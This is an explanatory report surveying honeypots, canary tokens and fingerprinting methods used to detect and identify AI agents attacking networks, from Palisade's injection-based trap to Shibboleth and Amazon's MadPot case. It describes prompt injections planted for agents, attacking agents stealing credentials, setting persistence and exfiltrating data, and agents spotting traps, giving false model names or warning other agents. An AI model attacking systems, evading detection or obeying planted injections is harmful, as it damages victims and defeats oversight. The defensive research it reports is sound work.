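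Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also planted obvious bait, including a link whose address contained the words "thisIsATrap". The models often followed such links, which the researchers expected a skilled human tester to avoid. People may be less careful than the researchers expected, since Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which all 120 professional testers interacted extensively with honeypots, even when warned. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the security firm Horizon3.ai's presentation of a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, compares 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human testers. It concludes that deception works on both people and AI, but for different reasons. Taking obvious bait is therefore weak evidence that a visitor is an AI.

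In a fuller test, an agent using GPT-4o attacked 11 practice machines, three times with planted traps and three times without. It broke into most of the undefended machines at least once and into none of the defended ones. Adding a warning about the traps to the agent's instructions cut the traps' success rate from 84% to 1%, but the agent also rejected 94% of the harmless material it read, which makes it much less useful to an attacker. GPT-4o and the other models in the study came out in 2024, and newer ones may be better at telling traps from ordinary files.

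### Honeypots that a language model runs

A fake key can record only that somebody used it. Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues (2026), in *Honeyval*, tested honeypots that hold a longer exchange because a language model writes every reply. The model receives a web application's specification and answers as that application would, with no real system behind it. The researchers imitated 16 applications this way and gave agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, goals such as deleting a database table. For comparison, they built simple decoys that answer by fixed rules.

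The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the model-run honeypots and 30.7 to the simple ones. Running the agent cost 3.5 times as much as running the honeypot, on average, though some agents built on a cheap model cost less than the honeypot. The agents recognised the model-run honeypots in about 24% of cases and the simple ones far more often. Gemini CLI flagged targets as honeypots most often, but many of those targets were real applications.

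The honeypot typically took more than three seconds to reply, and agents cited the delay as a reason for suspicion. In a separate test against Gemini CLI, a faster model cut the delay to 0.6 seconds, but the share of runs in which the agent recognised the honeypot rose from 38% to 50%. Instructing the honeypot to slip commands to the agent, a technique called *prompt injection*, raised the average recognition rate from 24% to 50% and shortened the exchanges.

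All of these agents knew which application to expect, and their instructions allowed them to report a honeypot and leave. Vero and colleagues note that their results apply to targeted attacks, not mass scanning. The tests also began with the agent already at the honeypot, so they do not measure how many agents would find one.

Agents also differ in whether they believe what they find once inside. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, had a language model plan decoys for web applications, then sent each attacker they identified to an isolated copy of the application. ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used, reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it also labelled another item as a decoy. Claude Opus 4.8, working as a single agent, never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs. In the 51 valid runs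 that used the planned decoys alone, ARTEX was identified by a fake page or other decoy in 23, and by its attack on a part of the application that the plan had marked as risky in the other 28.

### Cost, information and abuse

Canary tokens are cheaper than honeypots. A defender can get a token for free and has nothing to maintain, while Mittelsteadt and colleagues put the cost of honeypots at a few thousand dollars to millions. Language models may make honeypots cheaper to design. Planning the decoys for one application cost Roh and colleagues about $2 and took 7 to 16 minutes, though they had its source code and did not have to run the decoys on the open internet.

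An interactive honeypot costs more than a token, but it can record dozens of a visitor's actions. A token records only the time, the visitor's address and the place where the visitor found it. That may be enough for an alert, but describing an agent's method requires a sequence of actions.

A more realistic decoy also gives the visitor more to abuse. The fake AWS key opens nothing, so a thief gains nothing by using it, but a honeypot on a real computer can become a base for attacking other machines if its operators have not isolated it. *SoK* (Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) describes the conflict between realism and safety as a long-standing problem that language models seemed to resolve, because a model can imitate a computer without giving the visitor one. The operators still have to pay for every reply the model generates, so a visitor could run up their bill. If the bait is free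 computing power or free model access, a convincing decoy may have to supply a little of it, which would help the agent it was built to catch.

Visitors can also corrupt the records. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention attackers who fed legitimate security companies' web addresses to research honeypots, which led other defenders to block those companies. Zeltser warns that text sent to the decoy MCP server could carry hidden instructions into the system that receives its alerts. Some of the traps in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* run code on the visitor's machine, which raises legal and technical questions.

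A network could also combine tokens and honeypots by planting thousands of fake passwords that each open an interactive honeypot. It would run the longer exchange only when somebody used a password. The password would show where the visitor had been, and the honeypot would record what it did next.

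## How can a sensor tell that a visitor is an AI agent, and which one?

A person, an ordinary script and an AI agent can all send a honeypot the same stolen password. To tell them apart, researchers look for actions that require understanding English, which ordinary scripts can't do, at a speed people can't match. These tests can show that a language model is at work, but they miss any agent that doesn't respond to them. Identifying the model and its harness is a separate problem. In November 2026, researchers reported that purpose-built honeypots could identify the right model in about nine out of ten laboratory attacks, mostly because the agents gave their own names when a form required it.

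### The Palisade honeypot, 2024–25

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) describe a trap they ran for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They set up Cowrie, the program that imitates a remote-login (SSH) screen, to look like a weakly protected server, and planted prompt injections in the welcome message, some files and the output of common commands. In one welcome message, they told any language model to enter the command "cat8193" before continuing with its task. In another text, they explained that the command needed a key, the name of the first US president. A visitor that entered the command with "Washington" received a request for a poem about its original purpose, which they hoped would reveal its operator's instructions.

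A script would normally ignore the injected question because it doesn't interpret English. A curious person might answer it, so Reworr and Volkov also timed the replies. In their laboratory, agents built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, typically answered within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read the text and type. Most ordinary bots were just as fast, so speed alone can't distinguish an agent from a script. A visitor must therefore both answer the question and do so quickly to be identified as an agent.

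The researchers put the honeypot on 10 internet addresses in several countries. They made sure Shodan and Censys, the search engines for connected machines, listed it, and they gave it domain names that suggested government secrets. In about three months it recorded 8,130,731 interactions and 8 possible AI agents, or roughly one possible agent per million interactions.

Even those eight were uncertain. In one session, the visitor followed the injected instruction with a median reply time of 1.7 seconds, as Reworr and Volkov expected of an agent, but it never revealed its operator's instructions. In another, the visitor also followed the injected text but often took more than 10 seconds between commands. The researchers thought this was probably a person who happened to comply, but could not rule out a slow agent.

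The project continued after the paper, and by December 2025 the public dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed a total of 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen visits had passed the injection test, and three of those had also passed the timing test. Ten of the 14 came from three addresses, two of them almost adjacent, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate visitors. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report the same counts of 14 and three for early 2026, when the honeypot had recorded more than 21 million attempts.

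More than four million further attempts produced no new detection. Agents may have been rare on servers of this kind, or they may have visited and ignored the injected text. The honeypot's records don't show which explanation is right. The true number of agents could be higher or lower than the count, because the count may include people who followed the injected text and leave out agents that did not.

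### Why injected instructions are a weakening test

A honeypot can expose an attacker's agent by planting instructions for it to follow, but a malicious website can use the same method to take over a customer's shopping assistant. Developers therefore have a strong reason to make their models ignore instructions from strangers, and each improvement makes the honeypot's test less reliable.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on newer models. The injection was written as an important message from the user, the style that had worked best on GPT-4o, and told the agent to report its model and harness to an address on the server. Five models, including Claude Opus 5 and two from DeepSeek, attacked the server in a total of 30 runs, and none reported its real name.

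The agents sent 27 reports. Some were empty, some contained a placeholder such as "test-model", and others repeated a false name supplied by the injection. Even an empty report would be useful for detecting whether a language model is present, since an ordinary script would not normally send one.

Every agent also recognised the text as a prompt injection. In 12 of the 21 runs where a machine's name had not already revealed the laboratory, the agent concluded from the injection that the server was a honeypot or trap. The agents kept attacking but told their operators, and one recommended warning other agents. This fits the earlier finding by Vero and colleagues that injections doubled the rate at which agents recognised a honeypot. An attacker who receives such a warning can avoid the address in future, so the network may lose a sensor each time it uses an injection.

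The timing test has also become less reliable. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that an operator can slow an agent down to make it look human, though this also slows the attack. Some agents are slow anyway. In the part of one run that Pasquini and colleagues published, the model Kimi K3 took between 3 and 9 seconds to produce each piece of writing that the server required, so a test with a 1.7-second limit would have missed it. But one of those pieces was a coherent paragraph of about 60 words, finished within 9 seconds of the previous request, which is faster than a person can type. A time limit that depends on how much the visitor writes would therefore catch agents that a fixed limit misses, but it could also flag a person who pastes in text from a chatbot.

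### Asking an agent to register

A honeypot can also include a polite request that a well-behaved agent has no reason to refuse. *Let's Build Together* (Trent, 2026) presents Drosera, a free honeypot for websites that does this. Each page has a notice, in a hidden block and in a line at the foot of the page, inviting automated visitors to register and to describe in one sentence what they are working on. A visitor registers by requesting a web address that contains a signed ticket, which is different for every visitor.

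The ticket is part of a web address, so a crawler that requests everything resembling an address would return it without understanding the notice. Trent's view that a returned ticket is close to proof of understanding may therefore be too strong. A sensible sentence about the visitor's purpose would be better evidence.

Drosera's scoring is more cautious than that claim. It keeps three scores and never combines them, whereas most bot-detection tools add all their evidence into one suspicion score. Rapid requests, regular timing and a failure to load a page's images count as evidence of automation, but Drosera gives the verdict "agent" only if the visitor shows that it understood the notice or identifies itself. Trent's reason is that a fast script with forged details can show every behavioural sign without using a language model. An automatic check blocks any new version of the software that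 breaks this rule.

Trent set the weight of each sign by reasoning, because no suitable collection of real agent traffic existed to test them on. One known error is that the method labels a person who has switched off JavaScript, the code that makes web pages interactive, as "automation". A more serious problem is that it can't distinguish an agent that reads the notice and does nothing from a careful scraper. An assistant doing research for its user may well register, but an attacker's agent told to stay quiet probably won't. A warning network that relied on this method could therefore count many harmless agents and miss the hostile ones.

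Other techniques don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues designed 15 techniques against AI attackers, and most of them, such as passwords with invisible characters, don't need prompt injection.

### Signs in the visitor's behaviour

An agent that doesn't respond to any test may still look unusual in its other actions. daily.dev, a news site for programmers, summarises a case that Mario Candela recorded with Beelzebub, a free honeypot program. Within hours of going online, Candela's decoy website received 58 requests in 19 minutes from one address. The requests seemed to come in turn from curl (a simple download program), Python scripts and a web browser. The visitor tried fake passwords that Candela had hidden in comments, notes in a page's code that a browser doesn't display. It paused between bursts of requests and changed its approach partway through.

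Each of these signs fits an AI agent, but other visitors can produce them too.

| Sign | Why it suggests an agent | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing tools | A model can try another tool when one fails | A person with several tools, or a script that gives false names for itself |
| Using a password from a comment | A model reads the whole page, including comments | A script that searches for anything resembling a password |
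| Bursts and pauses | The harness runs several commands, then the model reads the results | A person who runs a script and reads its output |
| Changing approach | A model can revise its plan | A person doing the same |

The four signs are stronger evidence together than separately, but they aren't independent, since one skilled person with a few scripts could easily produce them all. The address was also an exit point of Tor, a network that hides its users' locations by sending many people's traffic through shared machines, so some of the 58 requests could have come from somebody else. An agent could plausibly have produced the session, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish that one did.

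Pauses are particularly hard to interpret. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that an agent that stops at decision points may be waiting for a human operator to approve the next step. A sensor might record similar gaps from an agent working alone, an agent under supervision and a person using no agent. Mittelsteadt and colleagues also say that most methods of telling agents apart from people and bots have not been tested experimentally against advanced agents that try to evade detection, and they expect reliable classification to require several signs at once.

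### Technical traces of web agents

Researchers can measure how well a method works if they know who made each visit. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, arranged this for agents that use web browsers. They built a set of decoy websites and visited them with six web agents, six older automation tools and their own browsers. For each visit they recorded three kinds of technical trace:

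- the network address and the company it belongs to
- the opening message of the encrypted connection, in which the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports
- browser details such as screen size, number of processor cores and permissions

The researchers trained a program on four-fifths of the visits and tested it on the rest. The program had to identify the tool behind each visit or recognise that the visitor was human. They left out the simplest download programs, which provide no browser details.

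| Traces used | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection only | 45.4% |
| Network address only | 59.6% |
| Address and connection | 80.6% |
| Browser details only | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

Agents that run on a company's own cloud were the easiest to recognise because their machines are uniform. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other tool in the study did. An agent on the user's own computer is harder to recognise because it shares the user's address and often the user's connection settings. Attempts at disguise sometimes made agents easier to recognise. One agent's stealth mode, for example, reported a permission setting that doesn't exist in normal browsers.

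Puzzles meant to prove that a visitor is human did much worse. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome got past every defence in the study when running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

The 99.3% would probably not hold on the open internet. All the human visits came from the researchers' two Linux computers, in two browsers, and the same machines appeared in both the training and the test data. Real visitors use thousands of combinations of device and browser, and since few of them are agents, even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. The strongest traces, such as screen size, also exist only when the visitor opens a page in a full browser, so a sensor can't record them from an agent that attacks a login service or fetches pages with a simple download program.

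This kind of fingerprint identifies the agent's software, but not necessarily the model inside it. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Whose Agent Are You?* by running three open-source agents on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so any difference between the agents had to come from their software. They could not do this for the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents, which each run on their own company's model.

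### How Shibboleth identifies a model

A defender rarely sees the attacker's own records. Pasquini and colleagues mention one exception, in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified a DeepSeek model and a harness called Hermes Agent from session logs the attacker had accidentally left exposed. Normally, a honeypot receives only requests and commands. In May 2026, Mittelsteadt and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet shown how to identify a model from inside a honeypot. They thought it might be possible, but warned that the agent's text could be short, mixed with commands and altered by the harness.

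Shibboleth deals with the shortage of text by requiring the agent to write some. Its name comes from a biblical story in which guards identified enemies by how they pronounced a word. Pasquini and colleagues treat a honeypot as a series of *gates*, each of which is a point where the visitor has to supply something, such as a username or a paragraph. A good gate gets different answers from different agents. They call this quality the gate's discriminative power, δ, and define it as

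δ(*g*) = E [ TV( *g*(*A*), *g*(*B*) ) ]

Here *A* and *B* are two different combinations of model and harness, and *g*(*A*) is the probability distribution of *A*'s answers at gate *g*. TV is the total variation distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap, and E is the average over all such pairs. δ ranges from 0, when all agents have the same distribution, to 1, when no two agents ever give the same answer and one answer is enough to tell them apart.

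Suppose a gate asks for a username. One agent enters "admin" 70% of the time and "root" 30%, while another enters "admin" 20% of the time and "root" 80%. The total variation distance between them is half the sum of the differences (50 points for each name), or 0.5. If both agents are equally likely to visit, a defender who guesses the more likely agent from a single username will be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% without the gate.

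One of the traps imitates an MCP server, the kind that provides agents with tools. It works like this:

1. The agent finds a server that offers passwords and keys for a group of electricity substations.
2. To open a session, it must state which model it runs on. MCP has an optional feature that lets a server use the visitor's model to write text, so the question looks like part of the protocol.
3. The trap refuses names in the wrong format, obvious placeholders and retired models that agents often name falsely. It restates the rule but never gives an example, because agents copy examples.
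4. Before it releases the keys, the trap requires three pieces of writing: a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. They have to reach a minimum length, and the agent can't submit the same text twice.
5. The defender takes the first valid model name as the answer. If there is none, the defender compares the writing with samples from known models.

For the comparison in the last step, a program breaks each text into overlapping strings of two to five characters and counts them, giving more weight to strings that few texts contain. It averages the counts over everything the agent wrote, then picks the known model whose average from earlier test attacks is most similar. A model that usually writes "rollback" will score differently from one that usually writes "backout", even if both describe the same procedure. To add a new model, the defender only needs a few samples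 of its writing.

### Why the first valid name is usually right

Agents readily named their models when asked, but not consistently. Across three traps that asked for a model, agents gave the true name at some point in 89% of runs and a false one in 32%, including 25% in which they gave both. In the most extreme case, a Grok 4.6 agent first called itself GPT-4o, gave its real name about three and a half minutes later, and went on to use 69 different labels in 123 attempts to connect.

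Agents that gave a false name usually gave that of an older, well-known model, possibly because such names are common in their training data. Thirteen of the 15 models called themselves a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 at least once. A defender who accepts the first name given in each run identifies the model correctly 76% of the time. The defender can use the pattern in the false names to improve on this, and skipping placeholders and retired models raises the accuracy to 89%.

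The researchers ran 15 models in up to four harnesses on seven kinds of task, such as stealing data or getting in unnoticed. The table gives the results when the program had samples from the same models, harnesses and tasks. The second trap imitates an office that approves technical changes and uses A2A, a protocol for messages between agents.

| Trap | Declared name only | Writing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
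| MCP server | 88% | 45% | 91% |
| A2A office | 90% | 54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | not collected | not applicable |

A random guess among 15 models would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing does contain evidence of which model produced it. But most of the success comes from agents truthfully naming their model. Adding the writing raises the overall success rate by only two or three percentage points. The gain comes mostly from models that tend not to name themselves, such as Tencent's Hy3, whose rate rose from 69% to 79%. When the researchers removed a whole harness or type of task from the samples and tested on it, the combined success rate stayed between 90% and 92%, mainly because a declared name doesn't depend on samples.

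An operator can weaken the method with one line of instructions. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became nearly useless for identifying the model, but the agents' writing still helped.

Against agents with no such instruction, the required field worked far better than an injection. In a direct comparison on the MCP trap, the field obtained the true name in 14 of 15 runs, and the injection in none of 30. No agent treated the field as hostile during the attack, probably because it is a condition for getting the keys and contains no order to the model that the agent could recognise as an attempt to take control of it.

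### How a harness reveals itself

The harness has less influence on what an agent writes, so Pasquini and colleagues identify the harness by how it handles data and commands. Their fourth trap imitates a system for updating a group of computers and does not request a name from the visitor.

One test uses passwords. Some harnesses hide anything that looks like a secret before the model reads it, and each follows its own rules. The trap leaves three credentials in a log, each in a different format. (A token here is a long string of characters that works like a password.)

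| Credential in the log | Hermes Agent | OpenClaw | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password inside a web address | Visible | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Token in two parts | Hidden | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Token in three parts | Hidden | Hidden | Visible | Visible |

If the visitor logs in with the complete three-part token, it is probably using OpenCode or Claude Code. Sometimes a model tries to log in with a credential that its harness has shortened. Hermes Agent replaces the missing part with three full stops (...) and OpenClaw with a single ellipsis character (…), so the failed login shows which of the two the visitor is using.

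A second test measures time limits by leaving one request unanswered for 150 seconds. Some harnesses cancel the slow command, while others leave it running and let the model continue with something else, each after its own fixed delay. A cancellation at exactly 30 seconds points to one particular harness. In a third test, the agent needs to check several computers. Some harnesses send all the checks at once, while others wait for each answer before sending the next.

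Together these tests identified the right harness in 92% of runs. The rate was 96% for Claude Code, 93% for OpenCode and 87% for each of the others. The researchers worked out the rules beforehand from the default settings of about twenty harnesses, rather than fitting them to the results. The evidence was decisive in 44% of runs, and the identification was correct in all of them. In another 47%, the identification was correct but the evidence was weaker, because the model could have caused the same behaviour, for example by setting its own time limit. Three of the six errors occurred in sessions of only four to six requests, so a visitor that leaves quickly may be impossible to classify. A software update that changes a time limit would also make the corresponding rule wrong.

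### What the laboratory results leave untested

All 15 models in the accuracy tests were already in the defender's collection, so these were *closed-set* tests, in which the right answer is always on the list. In an *open-set* test, some visitors are new, and the program has to label them "unknown". In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identify the models behind web-browsing agents from their actions and timing. They run an open-set test by removing one agent at a time from the training data and then including it in the test.

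Pasquini and colleagues also call their method open-set, but they mean that a defender can add a new model without retraining the program. When the program compares writing, it always picks the closest model in its collection. If a new model gave no valid name, the program would attribute its attacks to whichever older model wrote most like it. A network that tracked models this way could report a rise in attacks by an old model when a new one was responsible.

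A declared name can identify even an agent that was not in the laboratory tests. In a small trial on the open internet, one trap recorded a visitor as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, and the laboratory tests had included neither the model nor the harness. Outside a laboratory, however, the defender has no record of which agent actually visited and so cannot check the identification.

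Easier conditions can also produce a better score. Pasquini and colleagues describe Trace, a system by Ediga and Chattopadhyay that identifies a model's family from the commands it types on a honeypot. Trace identified the right family in 98% of sessions, but it was tested on only seven models, each from a different family, and a single hacking exercise. The Shibboleth tests were harder and more varied, but their final scores included five models that had been used to develop the traps. An AI system designed and revised the traps using trial attacks by those five, which were the hardest to identify. The traps may work less well on models that weren't used to design them.

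The laboratory agents also had one target each and an instruction to attack it. An agent with a list of a thousand servers might leave at the first refusal instead of writing three notes to get a set of keys. Every visitor in these tests was an AI agent, so the 90% to 92% accuracy applies only when a defender already knows that the visitor is an agent. A real network would first have to separate agents from people and scripts. Completing all the writing within seconds is strong evidence that a visitor is an agent, but most visitors to a public honeypot will never complete it.

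Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that attackers already divide the steps of an attack among several models, so some attacks may have no single model to identify. If one model wrote the log entry and another wrote the risk assessment, Shibboleth would average their styles and might identify either of them, or a third model that wasn't involved. The tests used one model per run, so they don't show how often this would happen.

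A correct fingerprint identifies software that many people use, so finding out who started the agent still means asking the company that runs the model. The notes that Shibboleth collects could help, because they contain timestamped text written by the model. A company that keeps records of its models' output could search for that text and find the account that produced it. No company has such records for an open-weight model running on a private machine, so in that case the fingerprint can only help link one attack to another.

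## What have honeypots recorded of AI agents since 2025?

Between 2025 and early December 2026, honeypot operators logged hundreds of thousands of requests to decoy AI services but attributed only a handful of visits to AI agents. Most of these projects aimed to learn who attacks AI services, and few ran a test that could tell an agent from a script, so the low count doesn't show that agents are rare.

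### Attacks by AI and attacks on AI

An attack by AI is one that an agent carries out. If it targets an AI service, it is also an attack on AI, a category that includes attacks on AI services by people and scripts.

| | Ordinary target | AI service as target |
|---|---|---|
| **Person or script attacks** | A botnet guesses passwords on a login server | A script steals keys from an exposed model server |
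| **AI agent attacks** | An agent logs in to the Palisade honeypot | An agent steals keys from a decoy MCP server |

*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) uses this distinction to separate its work from the Palisade study, which looked for agents attacking an ordinary server. *InferD* recorded attacks on AI services from any source, as most of the newer decoys do. Sekoia, a security company, ran a decoy of Flowise, a program for building AI agents, and caught an attacker who stole its credentials and tried to misuse its agent. The AI was also the target in August 2026, when somebody wrote fake tool descriptions containing hidden instructions into a decoy MCP server on one of Amazon's MadPot sensors. Faisal reports that the attacker was apparently testing the technique for later use.

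A rise in attacks on AI software can be mistaken for a rise in attacks by AI agents. Attempts to exploit AI software on MadPot rose ninefold during 2026, for example, but these were attacks on AI. Attempts against other technologies rose by only about 80%, according to Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*. Attackers had many AI services to target, as Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* counted 12,520 reachable MCP services on 28 April 2026, and the protocol doesn't require a login by default.

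### The first MCP decoys, 2025

GreyNoise, which sells data about internet scanning, put three kinds of decoy MCP server online in 2025. One was open to anybody, and one required a key. The third imitated a developer's machine with an exposed key, to see whether a visitor would use it. Scanners found every decoy within days, but the visits were the same one-off probes that any machine on the internet receives, and none contained an attack written for MCP.

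The company advertises its own MCP server in the same article, but reporting no attacks is an unlikely way to promote a product. A bigger weakness is that the summary gives neither the number of visits nor the length of the experiment, so the result can't set an upper limit on how often such attacks happened. mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* also points out that the experiment didn't cover MCP server code published on GitHub. An agent looking for tools might well search there before trying unlisted addresses.

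In the week ending 9 January 2026, GreyNoise identified three attack campaigns whose methods included injecting commands into MCP servers, according to OffSeq's *GreyNoise Labs Weekly OAST Report* (2026).

### Agents that used a decoy as their model

Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a much larger set of decoys, spread across several cloud providers and regions in 2026. The decoys imitated model servers, agents, MCP servers and gateways, which are programs that pass requests to AI providers. Zenity recorded nearly 10,000 attack attempts. About a third came from two campaigns against LiteLLM, a popular gateway. In one, eight addresses sent nearly 600 requests in the six weeks after a flaw was published on 10 April. In the other, more than 20 addresses made almost 3,000 attempts to make the gateway send its keys to the attacker.

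These were attacks on AI, but based on Zenity's description, they could have been carried out without an agent. Better evidence of agents came from visitors who wanted to use the decoys. An agent's harness has to send its model the instructions, the available tools and the results so far. If an attacker connects a harness to a decoy that looks like a free model server, the decoy receives all of that text. Its operators can then read what the agent is for, without inferring it from timing or tricking the agent into answering a question.

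Zenity describes three such cases:

- An attacker connected Strix, an agent built for testing security, to a decoy and aimed it at a real French shopping website. The instructions told it to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission. Repeated commands to retry suggested that a person was steering it.
- Somebody using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, sent a session through a decoy by accident. It contained a program for finding exposed LiteLLM servers across the internet, along with some of its results.
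- A group that had run out of paid credit used a decoy as a backup model for a system with five sub-agents.

According to Faisal, a MadPot decoy that imitated a language-model server similarly recorded an attacker directing a team of agents to guess passwords and look for flaws.

This is the strongest evidence of agents in any of the deployments, and it can also show what the operator wanted. The Strix agent was misused, because its instructions were to attack the shop. But the method finds only agents that borrow somebody else's model. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face already had a model and would have had no reason to connect. When an agent does connect, the decoy takes the place of the attacking model, so there is no attacking model to fingerprint, although earlier messages in the session may contain another model's writing.

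Zenity Labs' *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You* warns that attackers can use such a decoy against other targets if it permits too much, but that its operators learn almost nothing if it permits too little. In the Strix case, useful replies from the decoy would have helped an attack on a real shop.

Zenity sells protection for AI agents and builds its product's detection rules from these records, so it benefits if customers think such attacks are common. It describes the three cases individually and gives no total for agents, so the figure of nearly 10,000 can't be used as a count of them.

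### Three studies from the summer of 2026

From May to July, unnamed researchers ran an open MCP server as a decoy. OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, a repost of their findings, reports that about 1,000 sources reached the server, 596 of them used the MCP protocol, and 24 went on to exploit it. Those 24 ran 628 commands, read files 255 times and looked up secrets 248 times. Nineteen searched for credentials, and four tried to escape from the container, the isolated space in which the server appeared to run. Three stolen credentials were later used on a live AWS account, in two cases to run AI models at the owner's expense.

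The 24 attackers were not necessarily agents. MCP was designed for AI, but its messages follow a published format, so any script can send them. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July, but with only 24 attackers in total, one or two could account for most of that rise.

Hammouchi and Lenzini's honeypot, InferD, ran for eight weeks over the same months. It imitated 14 AI services on a single server and received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, 71% of which sent only one request. Neither of the two features built to reveal agents recorded anything. One was meant to log each visitor's successive tool calls, and the other gave out canary tokens and hidden markers that would show if a model had processed the stolen text.

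Hammouchi and Lenzini limit this result to their own deployment, for good reasons. They had not planted their fake keys where thieves collect keys, so there was little chance of anyone using one. InferD also answers every request with a prepared reply instead of running a model. This keeps it safe and cheap to run, but it fails any question that requires thought. It also replies within milliseconds, while a real model would take seconds. An agent that needs a working model could discover with one question that InferD isn't running one, and leave.

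The study's main discovery was a program for stealing cloud credentials. Three addresses sent it in 601 requests, using a LiteLLM feature that can start other software. If it had run, it would have searched for about 80 named secrets, tried the password stores of several cloud companies, and returned what it found disguised as a tool description. A larger version appeared three days after the first. This attack on AI was elaborate, but its author had fixed the steps in advance, so complexity alone is poor evidence of an agent.

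The third study, *OllamaDrama*, ran for 84 days from 29 June to 20 September. It used four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. Two were in a commercial cloud in Frankfurt and two were at a university. The four decoys received 290,887 requests from 2,793 addresses. Around 79% of the requests were only for the server's list of models or its software version.

At each location, one decoy gave fixed answers and the other remembered earlier requests and could do simple arithmetic. The researchers added the arithmetic because visitors kept testing whether a real model was answering. More than 31,000 prompts were questions such as 7 times 8. To look realistic, the decoys waited two or three seconds before replying, and nearly a minute when a visitor asked for a model that wasn't loaded.

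Some visitors sent prompts with a list of tools, including tools for reading and writing files. The researchers took this as a sign that somebody was trying to use the server as an agent's model. They may be right, but the list also included a weather tool, a stock example in programming tutorials, so some of these requests could have been tests. Unlike Zenity, they found nobody using a decoy to attack a third party, possibly because a decoy that can only do sums is no use to an agent like Strix.

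One set of requests could easily have caused a false alarm about an agent with no operator. A visitor tried five times to create a model called Drakonchik, describing it in the instructions as "an AI with a soul" and telling it to recruit students for a "sovereign AI research consortium". The instructions show how somebody wanted a model to talk, but they don't show that a model wrote them or that any such agent was running.

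### Fourteen decoys in the autumn

In late October, Vectoral put 14 decoys online that looked like carelessly configured LiteLLM, Ollama and vLLM servers (vLLM is another program for running models). *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Vectoral ran the decoys to collect data for the fraud detection product it sells to companies that provide AI models.

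| Type of request | Share of requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Checking models, versions and status | 76.5% | 9,853 |
| Looking for passwords and settings files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Attacks on other software | 6.4% | 1,427 |
| Using the model without permission | 5.8% | 630 |
| Getting round the model's rules or extracting its instructions | 1.8% | 32 |
| Looking for MCP and other tool servers | 1.4% | 2,161 |
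| Tampering with models and settings | 0.7% | 342 |

Only about 6% of the addresses ever sent a request for a model to write anything, so the headline number mostly reflects people and programs making lists of servers. For MCP, Lenhard's text gives 2,161 as the number of requests, but the table gives it as the number of addresses. The table is probably right, since MCP's 1.4% share of the total would be about 6,000 requests.

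Clients that did send prompts were usually checking whether the model was real. The most common type of prompt was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with the numbers changed each time so that a prepared answer would fail. One client asked 6,408 times for the answer to 17 × 19 and the text "ROUTER_OK", which suggests software choosing where to send its work. Such a check looks the same whether it comes from an agent, a chatbot or a business reselling access to stolen models.

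*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a malicious agent that searched for exposed language models in October and recruited other agents for a cryptocurrency-mining operation. The agent seems more likely to have been misused than to have gone rogue, because criminals commonly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The case shows how an attacker may be using agents, but it can't count as a honeypot detection because the headline and summary don't establish whether a honeypot, a victim or someone else detected the agent.

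### The MadPot visitor

The best-documented visit by a probable agent is one that Amazon published on 3 December 2026. Amazon had set up one of its MadPot sensors as an MCP server, with invented tools that seemed to fetch cloud credentials and run commands. The accounts by Antipov and Faisal give this sequence:

1. The visitor asked the server for a list of its tools.
2. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, it had picked the tool that returned cloud credentials, and it used the tool correctly.
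3. It tested the fake credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection over SSH.
4. It created scheduled jobs that would let it keep its access.
5. It listed storage areas, user accounts and web-delivery settings, and asked for a key to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.
6. It tried five ways of moving fake data out of the server, switching to another when one failed.

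The visit took 12 minutes and 42 seconds and consisted of 94 actions, with no syntax errors. Amazon concluded with "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent, because a person would have needed longer to understand tools they had never seen, and an ordinary script couldn't have used them at all. Amazon acknowledged that a carefully written script could have matched the speed.

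The 348-millisecond interval received the most attention, but it is weak evidence that an agent, rather than a script, sent the request. In Palisade's laboratory, agents typically took up to 1.7 seconds to answer, and a large model would have to be very fast to read several descriptions and write a correct request in a fifth of that time. A script could easily do so by searching the descriptions for a word such as "credential" and filling in the required fields. Either an agent or a script could also explain the lack of typing errors.

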